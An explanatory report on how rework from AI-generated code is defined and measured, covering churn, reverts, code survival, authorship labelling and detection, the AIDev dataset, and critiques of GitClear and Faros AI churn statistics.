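# How much rework AI-generated code leaves for human teams, and how it is measured

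## What counts as rework on code, and where does it arise?

Rework is the effort people spend correcting, undoing or redoing existing code, rather than extending it. Programmers did plenty of it before AI tools wrote any code, but the amount matters more now because AI writes so much of what companies ship. In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tracked 3.52 million code changes at a very large company (the researchers work at Google). They found that the AI-generated share of submitted code across the major programming languages rose from 29% in April 2025 to 69% in March 2026.

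*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) traces a small case in librealsense, Intel's open-source library for depth cameras. One of the library's test scripts pauses for a few seconds while a device starts up. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, replaced the bare number in that pause with a named constant, DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC. Programmers generally welcome such a change because a name explains what a number is for. But Copilot never defined the constant, so the script failed with an error when it reached that line. The fault stayed in the repository for more than three weeks, until a human maintainer defined the constant as 3. The definition is only a few words long, but commits don't record how long the maintainer spent working out why the script had failed.

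### The path of a code change

A coding assistant suggests or edits code while a developer works, and the developer decides what to keep. A coding agent takes on a whole programming task described in ordinary language, edits as many files as it needs, and can propose the result by itself. Many products, including Copilot, now do both. The developer or agent saves the work as commits, which are recorded, reversible sets of changes to the codebase, and then opens a pull request, which proposes those commits for the shared code.

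Automated checks run on the proposal. GitHub's *Status checks* lists builds, tests and code scanning among them. A build turns the source code into a working program, and tests run that program to check that it does what it should. Code scanning is a form of static analysis, which checks code for likely faults without running it. Static analysis can catch an undefined name like the one in librealsense if somebody runs it on the file and reads the result.

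Then a reviewer, usually another developer on the project, reads the change and approves it or asks for revisions. Some projects enforce both steps. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* describes common rules under which a pull request can't be merged until it has at least one approving review and has passed every required check.

In practice, checks and review overlap and repeat. In OpenStack, a large open-source cloud computing project, bots build and test code during review, and an author who thinks a failure is unrelated to the change can request a rerun. *Repeated Builds During Code Review* (2023) describes one author who requested two reruns and then abandoned that version of the change. The study counts any activity that uses resources without creating value as waste. This is broader than rework, because a rerun uses time and machines even when nobody rewrites any code.

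Merging a pull request makes it part of the shared code. Release, or deployment, puts the shared code into use. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) calls the time from commit to successful deployment "change lead time". DORA is a long-running research programme on how software teams perform. Any work people do on the code after deployment is maintenance, which can go on for years.

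### Where the extra work appears

A flawed change can cause extra work during review, in repairs soon after the merge, or in later maintenance, and it can make the program more expensive to run. Researchers measure each of these differently, and a figure for one is weak evidence about the others.

During review, the work consists of reading, commenting and revising. Tran and colleagues measure the time a change takes to merge and count comments, review rounds, failed builds and "blocking threads", which are points the writer must settle before submitting the code. None of these directly measures hours worked. Time to merge includes nights, weekends and waiting in a queue, and a comment count leaves out the time of a reviewer who reads for an hour and has nothing to add.

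Corrections made before the first commit are even harder to see. *Between the Commits* (2026) examines a codebase written entirely by Anthropic's model Claude. Tests caught the obvious coding errors before Claude committed the code, so those errors never appeared in the project's history, and the analysis of Claude's accuracy had to use records of its working sessions instead. Some industry definitions also leave out early corrections. Thoughtworks' *DORA metrics* (2026) describes rework as unplanned work to fix what a team had considered complete, which on a natural reading excludes anything a reviewer catches.

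Rework in the weeks after a merge is usually measured as code churn, the share of newly written lines that somebody changes or deletes soon afterwards. The time limit is a convention that varies between vendors. *Code Churn*, documentation from the engineering-metrics company minware, sets it at 14 days. *Code Churn LoC*, from a similar vendor, Hatica, sets it at 21 days and classes later edits as refactoring, which it regards as acceptable upkeep. An edit on day 18 therefore counts as churn only under Hatica's definition. Hatica also separates rewrites by the original author from rewrites by colleagues, which it labels "helping others". Older research used the term more broadly. O'Reilly's *Code Churn* starts from all the lines that a programmer adds, deletes or changes between two versions of a file, so a new feature raises churn whether or not it succeeds. Figures in the older and newer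 senses are not comparable. The debate over AI code has mostly used the newer sense, with a two-week window.

A revert is a commit that undoes an earlier change. It is a fairly clear sign that somebody regretted a merge, but counting reverts misses every fault that people fix with further edits instead. The vendor minware uses the term differently, counting any line that disappears within a day of merging as reverted, even if nobody issued a revert.

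Once code is in use, teams can count deployments instead of lines. Harvey defines the change fail rate as the percentage of deployments that cause failures in production, and the deployment rework rate as the percentage that are unplanned work to fix bugs. DORA's researchers suspected that the change fail rate was a proxy for rework, and they added the rework rate in 2024 to test the idea. In an example from the CD Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, a team that deploys ten times, with three of those deployments unplanned, has a rework rate of 30%. The rate counts each unplanned deployment equally, whether the fix took ten minutes or a whole weekend.

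Almost none of these measures would have caught the librealsense fault. The repair came after more than three weeks, outside both vendors' windows. A longer window would not have helped much, because churn counts lines that people change or delete. In the repair that Liu and colleagues show, the maintainer added a definition higher up in the file and left Copilot's line, which used the constant, unchanged. Nobody reverted the commit, and because the file was a test script, no user-facing deployment failed. Static analysis or a count of follow-up fixes would have caught the fault.

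Researchers mostly study later maintenance by following individual lines. Code survival is how long a merged line stays unmodified. Studies often report a hazard ratio, which is how likely AI lines are to be modified at any moment compared with human lines. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) gives the example of a day on which 1 in 1,000 untouched human lines changes. A ratio of 1.5 means that 1.5 in 1,000 untouched AI lines change that day.

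Another approach is to measure technical debt, the unfixed shortcuts or flaws in code that make later work slower or harder. Liu and colleagues estimate it by running static analysis on a file just before and just after an AI commit. They attribute to the commit any new warning on a line it changed, then check whether the warning persists in the project's latest version. This method can find flaws across more code than any team of people could read. But a warning is at best a prediction of future work, since some warnings are false alarms and a real flaw may never create work if nobody opens the file again.

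Code that is correct and passes review can still use more processor time and memory than it should, a problem that gets less attention. Tran and colleagues studied this in C++, a language common in programs where speed matters. They compared functions that AI had mostly generated with functions that people had mostly typed, matched the two groups by how much editing they had received, and followed each group's share of its application's computing over a year. Processor use grew to about 1.31 times its starting level for the AI-heavy functions and 1.25 times for the human-typed ones. Memory use grew to 1.36 times for the AI-heavy functions and 1.25 times for the human-typed ones. The paper reports these gaps as its main result, an increase of 5 to 8%. The AI-generated code contained roughly twice as many explicit loops and made fewer calls to shared libraries, which plausibly explains the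 gaps because optimised library code does the same work faster. The comparison is observational, and the matching cannot rule out that people gave AI different kinds of function to write.

It is debatable whether a running cost counts as rework, since a larger computing bill takes up no programmer's time. It leads to rework when somebody goes back to make the code faster. Some of that cleanup may never reach a person, because Tran and colleagues mention automated systems, built on language models, that already rewrite this kind of inefficient C++ in large data centres.

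### When a later edit is not rework

Line-based measures share a weakness because they count changes made for many reasons. *Software evolution*, a study of 89 long-lived open-source projects, lists seven ways a line can show up as changed in a project's history: deletion, renaming of something in the line, other edits, a move within the file, a move to another file, re-indentation, and altered spacing. The study treats only deletion and other edits as definite signs of a functional change. Even those may have nothing to do with a fault, since adding a feature usually means altering lines that worked.

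To measure how much of the change is cosmetic, Rahman and colleagues followed the lines that merged pull requests had added to 215 open-source projects. Of the edits that altered a line's content, 18.8% changed only whitespace. In one project, lingo.dev, a single commit restyled 128 lines that the coding agent Devin had written. That is 128 modifications of AI code if every touched line counts, but 17 if only edits that alter the code's structure do. According to its message, the commit was meant to fix a failing workflow, so it is fair to call it minor rework, but the 128-line count is a poor guide to the effort.

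To filter out cosmetic edits, the structural definition ignores changes to names, values and formatting, so it can miss bug fixes that only correct a value. In an example from Rahman and colleagues, a developer renames a variable in a discount function and changes the multiplier from 0.9 to 0.8. Their rule ignores the whole edit because the function still performs the same steps, even if 0.9 was a mistake and the edit fixed it.

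The reason for an edit is a better guide to whether it is rework. Maintenance researchers classify later changes as corrective (repairing faults), adaptive (adding functions or meeting new requirements), perfective (improving what already works) or preventive. Corrective changes are most clearly rework. After allowing for classification errors, Rahman and colleagues estimate that about one in four of the commits that modified recently merged code fixed a defect. *Between the Commits* also found, in a much smaller sample, that most changes were not repairs. Of 400 blocks of code that had changed once or twice, 270 had changed as part of planned development and the rest in reaction to a problem. How a change should be classified is sometimes disputable. Simple keyword rules classify the lingo.dev restyling as a defect repair because its message starts with "fix:", but two of the three language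 models that Rahman and colleagues tried classified it as an improvement.

### The need for a human comparison

The one-in-four figure held for both human and agent code. Human code has always needed correcting, and maintaining software has long cost more than writing it. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis in which the software engineer Barry Boehm put maintenance at around 70% of software's total cost. A count of fixes to AI code therefore means little without the same count for human code.

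A fair comparison also has to account for the age of the code. *Software evolution* studied projects with at least ten years of history, chosen from 2018 data, before AI coding tools were in general use. In the typical project, half of all lines lasted 2.37 years or longer. The risk of change was highest for new lines and fell as they aged. Most AI code is new, so it would look unstable next to the average line in an old codebase even if it were just as good.

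The size of a change can also affect how much rework it gets. Tran and colleagues found that the median AI-generated C++ change touched 89 lines, compared with 33 for the median human change, and that a larger part of the AI changes was new code. A longer change gives a reviewer more to comment on, whoever wrote it. The projects in which each tool is used also differ. In the data of Rahman and colleagues, code from Devin appeared in only 31 of the 215 projects, and those projects had a median of 9 contributors, compared with 4 for the rest. If such projects happen to rewrite their code quickly, Devin's code will seem short-lived for reasons unrelated to its quality. Comparing AI and human code of similar age within the same project is safer.

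That design needs code that people are known to have written, which is getting hard to find. Liu and colleagues used no human baseline for this reason. Developers can use AI without leaving a trace in a project's records, so a supposedly human group might contain a good deal of AI work, and commits labelled as AI may include human edits. Their data can show how many flaws came in with AI-labelled commits and how long those flaws lasted, but not whether human programmers would have introduced fewer.

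## How can anyone tell which code an AI wrote?

Git, the system that stores most projects' history, records who saved each change, when, and with what message. It has no field for whether a person typed the code or a model generated it. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence or, inside a few companies, on records from the editing tools. Every method mislabels some code, and those errors affect any comparison of rework on AI and human code.

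### Traces in commit records

The most common method is to look for marks that AI tools leave behind. Liu and colleagues searched for four: a dedicated bot account, an author email belonging to an AI company, an author name such as "Cursor Agent", and a "Co-authored-by" line crediting the tool at the end of the commit message. They found traces of 29 tools. Some marks are specific to one tool. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, counted 385,668 commits containing the words "Generated by Replit", and another 25,215 from 355 developers whose author names ended in "(aider)".

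A trace is good evidence that a tool was involved. Two members of Liu's team checked 100 labelled commits by hand and confirmed 99; the other commit's repository was no longer available. But they checked against the same metadata and messages that had produced the labels. The check therefore shows that the rules identified traces correctly, but it doesn't measure how many AI commits left no trace.

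Most of a project's AI-written commits can go unlabeled in its Git history. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a mathematics project in which AI sessions generated all the code and all 2,778 commits, but only 788 commits (28.4%) named an agent. The early sessions ran on developers' own machines and used the Git identity already set up there, so the other 72% are credited to people.

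Users can also switch the traces off. Claude Code lets users replace its credit line with any text, and Cursor lets users and administrators turn off the one it adds (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, *Agent or Human?*, 2026). Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases, so a jump in labelled commits may reflect a new default rather than more AI use. Some projects also tell agents not to credit the AI. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined the instruction files that projects write for agents. Among files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% prohibit the credit and 3.5% require it.

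Sometimes nobody can establish whether an AI wrote the code. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. None of its commits carried an agent's mark. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor replied that they had used AI only for autocompletion. A dataset that identifies AI code by the marks agents leave would label those commits as human-written.

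### Signs that a project uses AI

Some studies look at whole projects instead. A configuration file for Cursor or Claude Code in a repository suggests that somebody there uses the tool, and researchers can compare the project before and after the file appears. Liu and colleagues point out that such a file doesn't show which commits or files the AI generated. Work done entirely by hand after the file appears therefore counts as AI-assisted.

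A project with the file may not use AI regularly. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found no AI-labelled commits in 26.73% of the adopting projects it analysed. Some of their developers may have tried a tool and dropped it. Others may commit the agent's code themselves, which leaves no label.

Code comments offer finer detail, because programmers sometimes write "generated by ChatGPT" above a function. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for 66 such phrases. A comment may only mean that the program calls ChatGPT, so they filtered the results with rules and a language model, which left 19,816 files. Hand checks confirmed that AI had been used to write code in 88 of 100 files accepted by the rules and 85 of 100 accepted by the model. The team also identified which function or file each comment referred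 to, and was right for 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files. The method finds only code that someone chose to label with such a comment.

For human-written code to compare against, Mao and colleagues used code from the same repository before its first known AI commit. This reduces the risk of hidden AI code, but it means the human code is older than the AI code. Horikawa and colleagues found that, across 1,224 repositories, people now write longer commit messages and change more lines per file than they did before mid-2021. Recent human code is therefore a fairer comparison, though it is more likely to include hidden AI code.

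### Detectors

If the marks are missing, a detector might recognise AI work from its content. Horikawa and colleagues tested this on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories. They removed the signatures, trained detectors on some repositories and tried them on others. The best detector had an area under the ROC curve of 0.859, which means it would rate a random agent commit as more likely to be AI-written than a random human commit about 86% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%.

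Labelled agent commits made up only 5.9% of the test set, which limits how useful the detector is. In a batch of 10,000 commits with the same mix, about 590 would carry an agent's label. At its chosen threshold, the detector would flag roughly 290 of them along with about 590 human-labelled commits, so only a third of its flags would be right. Some of the apparent false alarms may be AI commits that nobody labelled, so the true precision could be better, but nobody can check that without the missing labels.

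*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) reports a more encouraging F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, of 0.89 out of 1 on pull requests. But the test used equal numbers of AI and human pull requests, which makes precision much higher than it would be where AI work is scarce.

Both studies found that the detectors depend mostly on how the change is described. The typical Claude Code commit message was 73 words long, compared with 10 for human messages in the same repositories. Ghaleb's score fell to 0.65 when the detector used only code. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month, their best detector's score for Claude Code dropped from 0.860 to 0.600. The descriptions also change over time, and the detection score for Copilot fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months as fewer of its commits carried a standard template.

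A detector that relies on the size of a change will tend to put long changes in the AI group, which would distort any comparison of review effort.

### Recording the author as the code is written

Tool logs don't depend on commit settings. An editor can record each suggestion and whether the developer accepted it, and an agent can keep session records like those used in *Between the Commits*. But a log covers only the tool that keeps it, and accepted text may never reach the project. Tran and colleagues report that Google's developers filter out a substantial amount of generated text before submitting a change.

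Google's system records the origin of each changed byte (roughly, each character) as developers write code, then carries those records forward to the lines and functions of the submitted version. This lets it measure mixed authorship, which commit labels handle badly. If a developer accepts a 30-character completion and types ten more characters on the same line, the line counts as 75% AI. If static analysis finds a fault there, three quarters of the fault counts towards the AI rate and one quarter towards the human rate.

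Google's method is the best available, but it still makes errors. AI and human edits can overlap on the same bytes, and the system can't always match what somebody wrote to what they finally submitted. The rise in Google's AI share to 69% covers only code whose origin the system has recorded, and it combines autocompletion, chat and agents, from a mix of models that changed during the year. Code that a developer retypes from a chatbot in another window presumably counts as human. Few organisations control their editor, review system and code store closely enough to copy the method, so public research has to do without it.

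### The AIDev dataset

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the collection that much of that public research relies on. It contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) in 116,211 GitHub repositories. A curated subset includes reviews, comments and code changes for 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity on GitHub. Codex opened 87% of the pull requests in the full collection.

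The evidence behind AIDev's labels varies by agent. Copilot and Devin use their own bot accounts. The other three usually work through the account of the developer who launched them, so AIDev relies on clues such as a branch name beginning "codex/". Claude Code's label is the weakest because it depends on a credit line that the tool adds. Ghaleb found that line in all 458 Claude Code pull requests in the curated part of the dataset. Pull requests from developers who had turned the line off would be missing from the Claude Code group and might be counted as human.

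In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) checked how much of the agent group's code was the agents' work by reading the source-file commits in 325 merged pull requests, drawn at random in proportion to each agent's share. The agent had made every substantive change in 67.1% of them, the agent and a person had both made some in 21.8%, a person had made all of them in 6.2%, and 4.9% were unclear. A second reader labelled 100 of the same pull requests and agreed closely. Labels for Devin were more reliable than those for the other agents. Among the audited pull requests that entered the survival study, Devin had contributed substantively to 98.4% of its own, and the other agents to 82.8% of theirs. "Agent code" in AIDev therefore usually means code that an agent mostly wrote, with some human work mixed in. Excluding the pull requests that people had written did not change the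 study's main survival estimate.

The human comparison group seems to include some AI-written code. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), the first paper on the dataset, counted pull requests from the same popular repositories as human if no autonomous agent was detected. Ghaleb found explicit signs of AI authorship in 334 of the 6,618 human pull requests, or 5.0%. In their follow-up study, Rahman and colleagues examined 200 and estimated 5.5%, with a plausible range of 2.8% to 8.9%. They also attributed 21.0% to ordinary automation, such as bots that update a project's libraries. The bots wrote only 676 of the 378,756 lines counted as human in the study, so they hardly affect a count of lines, but they could distort a count of pull requests.

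AIDev is also old by the standards of this field. Its curated agent pull requests date from 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), and vendors have replaced the models behind those agents several times since. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) reports that an update in May 2026 changed only the metadata. Horikawa and colleagues used a version that runs to March 2026, but only to choose repositories, and they collected the commits themselves. Claude Code made 83% of the labelled agent commits in their collection, which runs from June 2025 to August 2026, but under 1% of AIDev's pull requests. Part of the difference arises because they had to leave out Codex, whose commits their rules couldn't identify. Still, studies that follow AIDev code for months after the merge, including the main survival results,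 describe the agents of early 2025.

### What hidden AI code does to a comparison

Suppose that 6% of AI changes need a fix and 3% of human changes do. The true ratio is 2. Now suppose that 30% of the "human" group is really unlabelled AI code. The group's measured rate becomes

0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 6% = 3.9%

and the measured ratio falls to 6 ÷ 3.9, or about 1.54. Nearly half of the excess has disappeared, although neither kind of code has changed. At the 5.5% that Rahman and colleagues estimated for AIDev, the same sum gives a ratio of about 1.90, which is a small error. Human work in the AI group pushes the same way. If 6.2% of the AI group were human code as well as 30% of the human group being AI, the ratio would be about 1.49.

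The 30% is an illustration, and nobody knows the real figure for 2026. AIDev's human sample dates from the first half of 2025, and the tools have spread a great deal since then, so 5.5% is probably too low for newer data.

The calculation also assumes that hidden AI code needs fixing as often as labelled AI code. If hidden code needed fixes 9% of the time, the measured ratio would fall to 1.25, and at 13% it would fall to 1, hiding a real difference. If the hidden code came from careful developers and needed fixes only 3% of the time, the human rate would stay at 3% and the measured ratio at 2, which would overstate the problem for AI code as a whole. Rahman and colleagues allowed for this by testing several assumptions about how often hidden code changes.

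### Why labelled commits may be unusual

Labelled AI code probably differs from unlabelled AI code. Pull requests that an agent opens from a bot account are nearly always labelled, but developers who accept completions or paste a function from a chat window usually leave no label. Labelled samples therefore overrepresent whole tasks handed to an agent, compared with small pieces of help that a person has already read and adapted.

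Samples of disclosed AI code can over-represent particular people. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) found a project where half of the 2026 commits disclosed AI use, and one maintainer had made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits, so a study of that project's disclosed AI code would mostly measure one programmer's work. In a university programming course, *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) found no AI co-author lines in 23,065 student commits, and the students who did acknowledge AI did so in ordinary prose. It is unclear whether this bias raises or lowers the rework figures, because people who don't disclose AI use may be careless, or they may have rewritten the output so thoroughly that they regard it as their own.

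Standard records of AI use would help, but the 2026 efforts have mostly come from individual projects, each with its own rules. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found that 48.8% of open-source AI policies require contributors to disclose AI use, while 46.6% give no guidance on disclosure. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes projects that recommend a "Co-Authored-By" or "Assisted-By" line. One project, picoclaw, asks contributors to choose between fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated and mostly human-written, which would be far more useful to researchers than a yes or no. Even co-author lines are inconsistent. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that agents sometimes capitalise them differently, so an exact text search can miss some.

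Asking for disclosure doesn't guarantee it, either. All eight mainstream scientific projects in the quantum software study request it, yet in the median project only 4.56% of 2026 pull requests included a disclosure. Horikawa and colleagues would prefer that the agents' makers record authorship when code is committed, because no detector can reliably restore a signature that someone has removed.

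## Has code been rewritten more often since AI tools spread?

Many claims that AI has increased rework across the industry go back to GitClear, a company that sells analytics software to engineering managers, including tools that compare code quality at different levels of AI use. Since January 2024, it has published several studies of how programming has changed as AI tools spread. It recommends its own products in these reports and benefits if managers worry about code quality. But it has published many of its raw counts, so outsiders can redo some of the calculations.

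### How GitClear measures churn and copying

Git's own statistics count only the lines a change adds and deletes. *Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024), written by GitClear's chief executive and chief technology officer, describes how the company sorts those lines more finely. A moved line is one that somebody cut and pasted unchanged into another file or function. A copy/pasted line is identical to a line in a different file or function of the same commit. Later GitClear studies also count duplicated blocks, runs of five or more repeated lines. Harding and Kloster read moved lines as a sign that developers are reorganising code for reuse. They worry about copies because somebody may later have to combine several versions of the same code.

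A line can be labeled as churn in addition to these labels. GitClear counts a line as churn if it is reverted or substantially revised within the usual two weeks. Harding and Kloster interpret churned lines as code that was incomplete or wrong when its author pushed it.

GitClear calculates its published churn rate by dividing churned lines by all changed lines, including deletions and moves, so the rate is not the share of new lines that churn. For 2023 it is 2,952,912 out of 53,444,702, or 5.5%. Dividing by added and copied lines alone gives about 7.0% for 2020 and 10.5% for 2023. On that basis churn rose by about half over the three years, compared with two thirds by GitClear's published rate.

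It is also unclear when the two-week period starts. The published report counts lines pushed to the repository, which could include a developer's unfinished branch. An online draft, GitClear's *Coding on Copilot*, counts only lines pushed to the main branch, yet its counts are identical. If the published wording is right, GitClear's churn includes some ordinary drafting before anyone merges the code.

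### The 2024 report and the 7.1% projection

Harding and Kloster analysed 153 million changed lines from January 2020 to December 2023. About two thirds came from private companies and the rest from open-source projects, mostly run by Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Churn rose from 3.3% in 2020 to 3.6% in 2021, 4.0% in 2022 and 5.5% in 2023. Over the same period, moved lines fell from 25.0% to 16.9% of changes, and copy/pasted lines rose from 8.3% to 10.5%.

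The same table gives churn of 7.1% for 2024, which was a forecast because the report came out in January 2024. Harding and Kloster asked an OpenAI model to fit a quadratic curve to the values for 2022 and 2023, but infinitely many quadratic curves pass through two points. The model's answer lies on the straight line through them, since adding the previous year's rise of 1.56 to the 2023 value of 5.53 gives 7.09. The model's output, reproduced in the appendix, included a warning that a quadratic fitted to two points could produce large errors.

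Other writers soon dropped the word "projected". DevClass, a news site for developers, reported churn as "now at 7.1 percent". Larridin, another company that sells AI measurement, gives 7.1% as the rate for 2025 and credits GitClear's later study of 211 million lines, but that study's data end in December 2024. The newsletter leodev says churn has doubled since 2021, which the 2024 report had only forecast.

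GitClear's later figure for 2025 is lower. LeadDev's *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI* (2025), the slides for a talk on GitClear's data, puts churn at 3.3% in 2022 and 5.1% in 2025, a rise of about half but well short of 7.1%. The 2024 report had put churn in 2022 at 4.0%, so GitClear must have changed its data or its method in between. Both series show an increase, but they shouldn't be combined into one trend.

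### The 2025 report

GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) extended the data to 211 million changed lines, covering January 2020 to December 2024. Its main finding was that copy/pasted lines outnumbered moved ones for the first time. LeadDev's *How AI generated code compounds technical debt* (2025) describes an eightfold rise in duplicated blocks during 2024, whereas GitClear's page for the report advertises "4x more code cloning". The two figures probably use different measures or baselines. GitClear's page also mentions an increase in churn but gives no percentage, and getting the full report requires a business email address.

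Bowley's blog post *Gitclear's latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact* highlights a related measure, the age of the code that developers revise. In 2024 only 20% of modified lines were more than a month old, down from 30% in 2020. The 2024 report had put the 2020 figure at about 25%, so this series seems to have been revised too. The shift toward revising newer code may mean that new code needs fixing sooner. But the same shift would be expected if developers simply wrote more new code, because more of the code available to revise would be recent. Bowley also notes that the technology industry laid off many people over the same period, which could have affected code quality regardless of AI.

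### Why a trend across all code says little about AI code

GitClear's totals in these two reports mix human and AI code, with no marker to separate them. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* criticizes the company's reports for this. The overall churn rate of 5.53% in 2023 is consistent with very different rates for AI code. If AI wrote 30% of the lines that year and human lines kept churning at the 2022 rate of 3.97%, AI lines would have churned at about 9.2%. If AI wrote only 10% of the lines, at the same human rate, they would have churned at nearly 20%. If churn rose equally for all code, for some unrelated reason, AI lines would have churned at 5.53%.

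Harding and Kloster report a correlation of 0.98 between churn and Copilot use. However, they assumed that 0% of the developers in their data used Copilot in 2021, 5 to 10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023, based on surveys and GitHub's announcements, rather than measuring its use. With only four yearly points, almost anything that grew slowly and then quickly over those years would correlate just as well.

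The sample also grew from 497 repositories and 12,761 committers (people who made commits) in 2020 to 1,294 repositories and 21,700 committers in 2023. If the newer customers rewrote their code more often, churn would rise without any team changing its habits. Following a fixed set of projects would avoid this problem.

Some of the trends also look different when measured per committer. Moved lines fell by a third as a share of all changes, but only from about 454 to 417 per committer, while added lines per committer rose from about 711 to 1,043. Most of the fall in the moved share therefore came from people adding more code, rather than moving much less of it. Churned lines also rose per committer, from about 60 to 136, so developers in GitClear's sample were rewriting more recent code in 2023, whatever the cause.

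Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested GitClear's claim independently in *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* and found no general increase in churn, although the effects were stronger where developers had used AI to generate content. They took 151 open-source projects whose developers had mentioned using ChatGPT or Copilot, treated the first mention as the start of AI use, and looked for a break in each project's churn at that point. This design compares each project with its own past, which GitClear's yearly totals can't do. However, developers may have used the tools for months before anyone mentioned them, which would make any break harder to detect. The sample also dates from February 2024, before coding agents were common, so the result doesn't show what has happened since.

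### Heavy users and the denominator problem

In January 2026 GitClear began measuring AI use directly. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) used data from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code to sort 2,172 developer-weeks by how much AI each developer used. The data came from commercial teams between September and December 2025. According to the report's summary, heavy users "churn code at a 9x higher rate". GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* adds that the same users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code.

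The ninefold figure compares the number of churned lines per week, so calling it a "rate" is misleading. Suppose one developer adds 1,000 lines and rewrites 50 of them, a churn rate of 5%, while another adds 8,000 and rewrites 450, a rate of 5.6%. The second developer has nine times as much churn, but each line is only slightly more likely to need rewriting. The count still matters to a team because rewriting 450 lines takes more effort than rewriting 50, but it isn't evidence that the code is nine times worse.

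GitClear's headline figures have the same problem. If heavy AI users wrote 4 times as much durable code as non-users and had 9 times the churn, they churned about 2.25 times as much per unit of output. If they wrote 10 times as much, they churned slightly less per unit than non-users. Harding's detailed results narrow the range. The last row of this table divides churn by Diff Delta, GitClear's measure of durable change.

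| Per developer per week | Non-users | Regular AI users | Power users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churned lines | 9 | 87 | 173 |
| Durable change (Diff Delta) | 221 | 938 | 3,084 |
| Churned lines per 100 points of Diff Delta | 4.1 | 9.3 | 5.6 |

The ninefold figure is for regular users, whose durable output was about four times that of non-users. Relative to output, their churn was therefore about 2.2 times as high, which matches Harding's calculation. The gap was much smaller for power users, who had 19 times the churn and 14 times the durable output of non-users, though Harding warns that this group is small. Diff Delta is a score, not a line count, so these ratios are only a proxy for a true churn rate. They do suggest that heavier AI use came with more rewriting even after allowing for volume. Regular users also had 4.1 times as many copy/pasted lines as non-users, but that was roughly in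 proportion to their output.

Not all of the difference can be credited to AI. Harding argues that heavy AI users are more often senior engineers, people at startups, or people having an unusually productive week. The median startup developer in GitClear's data produces 89% more durable code than the median developer at a large company. Startups also build more prototypes, which teams tend to rewrite regardless of who wrote them. The seniority argument is weaker because Harding infers seniority partly from how often heavy users commit code, which is part of what the argument is meant to explain.

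A better comparison is between developers and their own past output. Regular AI users produced about 25% more than in the same week a year earlier, a far smaller gap than the 4.2-fold difference between them and non-users. The 25% figure combines commits and Diff Delta, so it doesn't show whether their churn also rose. If churn varies between people as much as output does, much of the ninefold churn gap may have existed before they took up AI.

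Harding is also more cautious about churn than the 2024 report, which used the term "mistake code". Harding now lists many causes, including indecision about what the product should do, and suggests that senior developers polish AI output through heavy churn before it reaches review. The published definition of churn does count edits on an unmerged branch. If so, some of the extra churn is developers tidying up their own work, which colleagues never have to deal with.

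### The 2026 study with GitKraken

GitClear and GitKraken, a maker of Git tools, analysed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), duplication rose 81% and moved code fell 70%. Changes to code that nobody had touched for more than a year have fallen 74% since 2023. Code that catches errors without dealing with their cause rose 47%. These figures mostly concern work that developers are postponing, which could lead to rework later.

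LeadDev gives no figure for churn, the measure closest to rework already done, but Harding told the site that it had risen "only somewhat". That is much milder than the 2024 forecast of a doubling, and it comes after two years in which coding agents became common. The study found that AI-assisted commits made up a quarter of all commits. Most of the code behind its totals therefore came from commits that GitClear did not count as AI-assisted, so the older objection applies here too.

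### Faros AI's 861% rise

The largest increase in churn reported in 2026 comes from Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash*, which uses a different definition of churn. *The Acceleration Whiplash* draws on two years of data from 22,000 developers. For each team, Faros AI, which also sells engineering analytics, compared the two quarters of lowest AI use with the two of highest use. Churn was 861% higher in the high-use quarters, or 9.6 times the level in the low-use quarters. The report also found more bugs and incidents, which are separate from churn.

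Faros AI defines churn as the ratio of lines deleted to lines added in merged code during a quarter. This ratio accounts for the volume of new code, so the denominator problem above doesn't apply in the same way. But it counts deleted lines of any age, so removing a line from a ten-year-old module counts the same as removing a line AI wrote last week. Faros AI acknowledges this and says developers may be replacing poor AI code, finally clearing out old systems, or returning sooner to code they never liked. It says it can't distinguish between these explanations from its data.

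GitClear's counts offer a rough check on Faros AI's 861% increase in the ratio of deleted to added lines. In GitClear's 2024 report, developers deleted about 50 lines for every 100 they added in both 2020 and 2023, and its 2025 slides imply about 49. If Faros AI's teams had started near that level, a 9.6-fold rise would mean deleting almost 480 lines for every 100 added. Their codebases would be shrinking fast, which seems very unlikely. The teams probably started from a much lower ratio, where even a modest change can produce a huge percentage. For example, a team that went from deleting 1 line per 100 added to deleting 20 would show a rise of 1,900%. Faros AI removed outliers, but the 861% is still a poor guide to how much recent code people had to redo.

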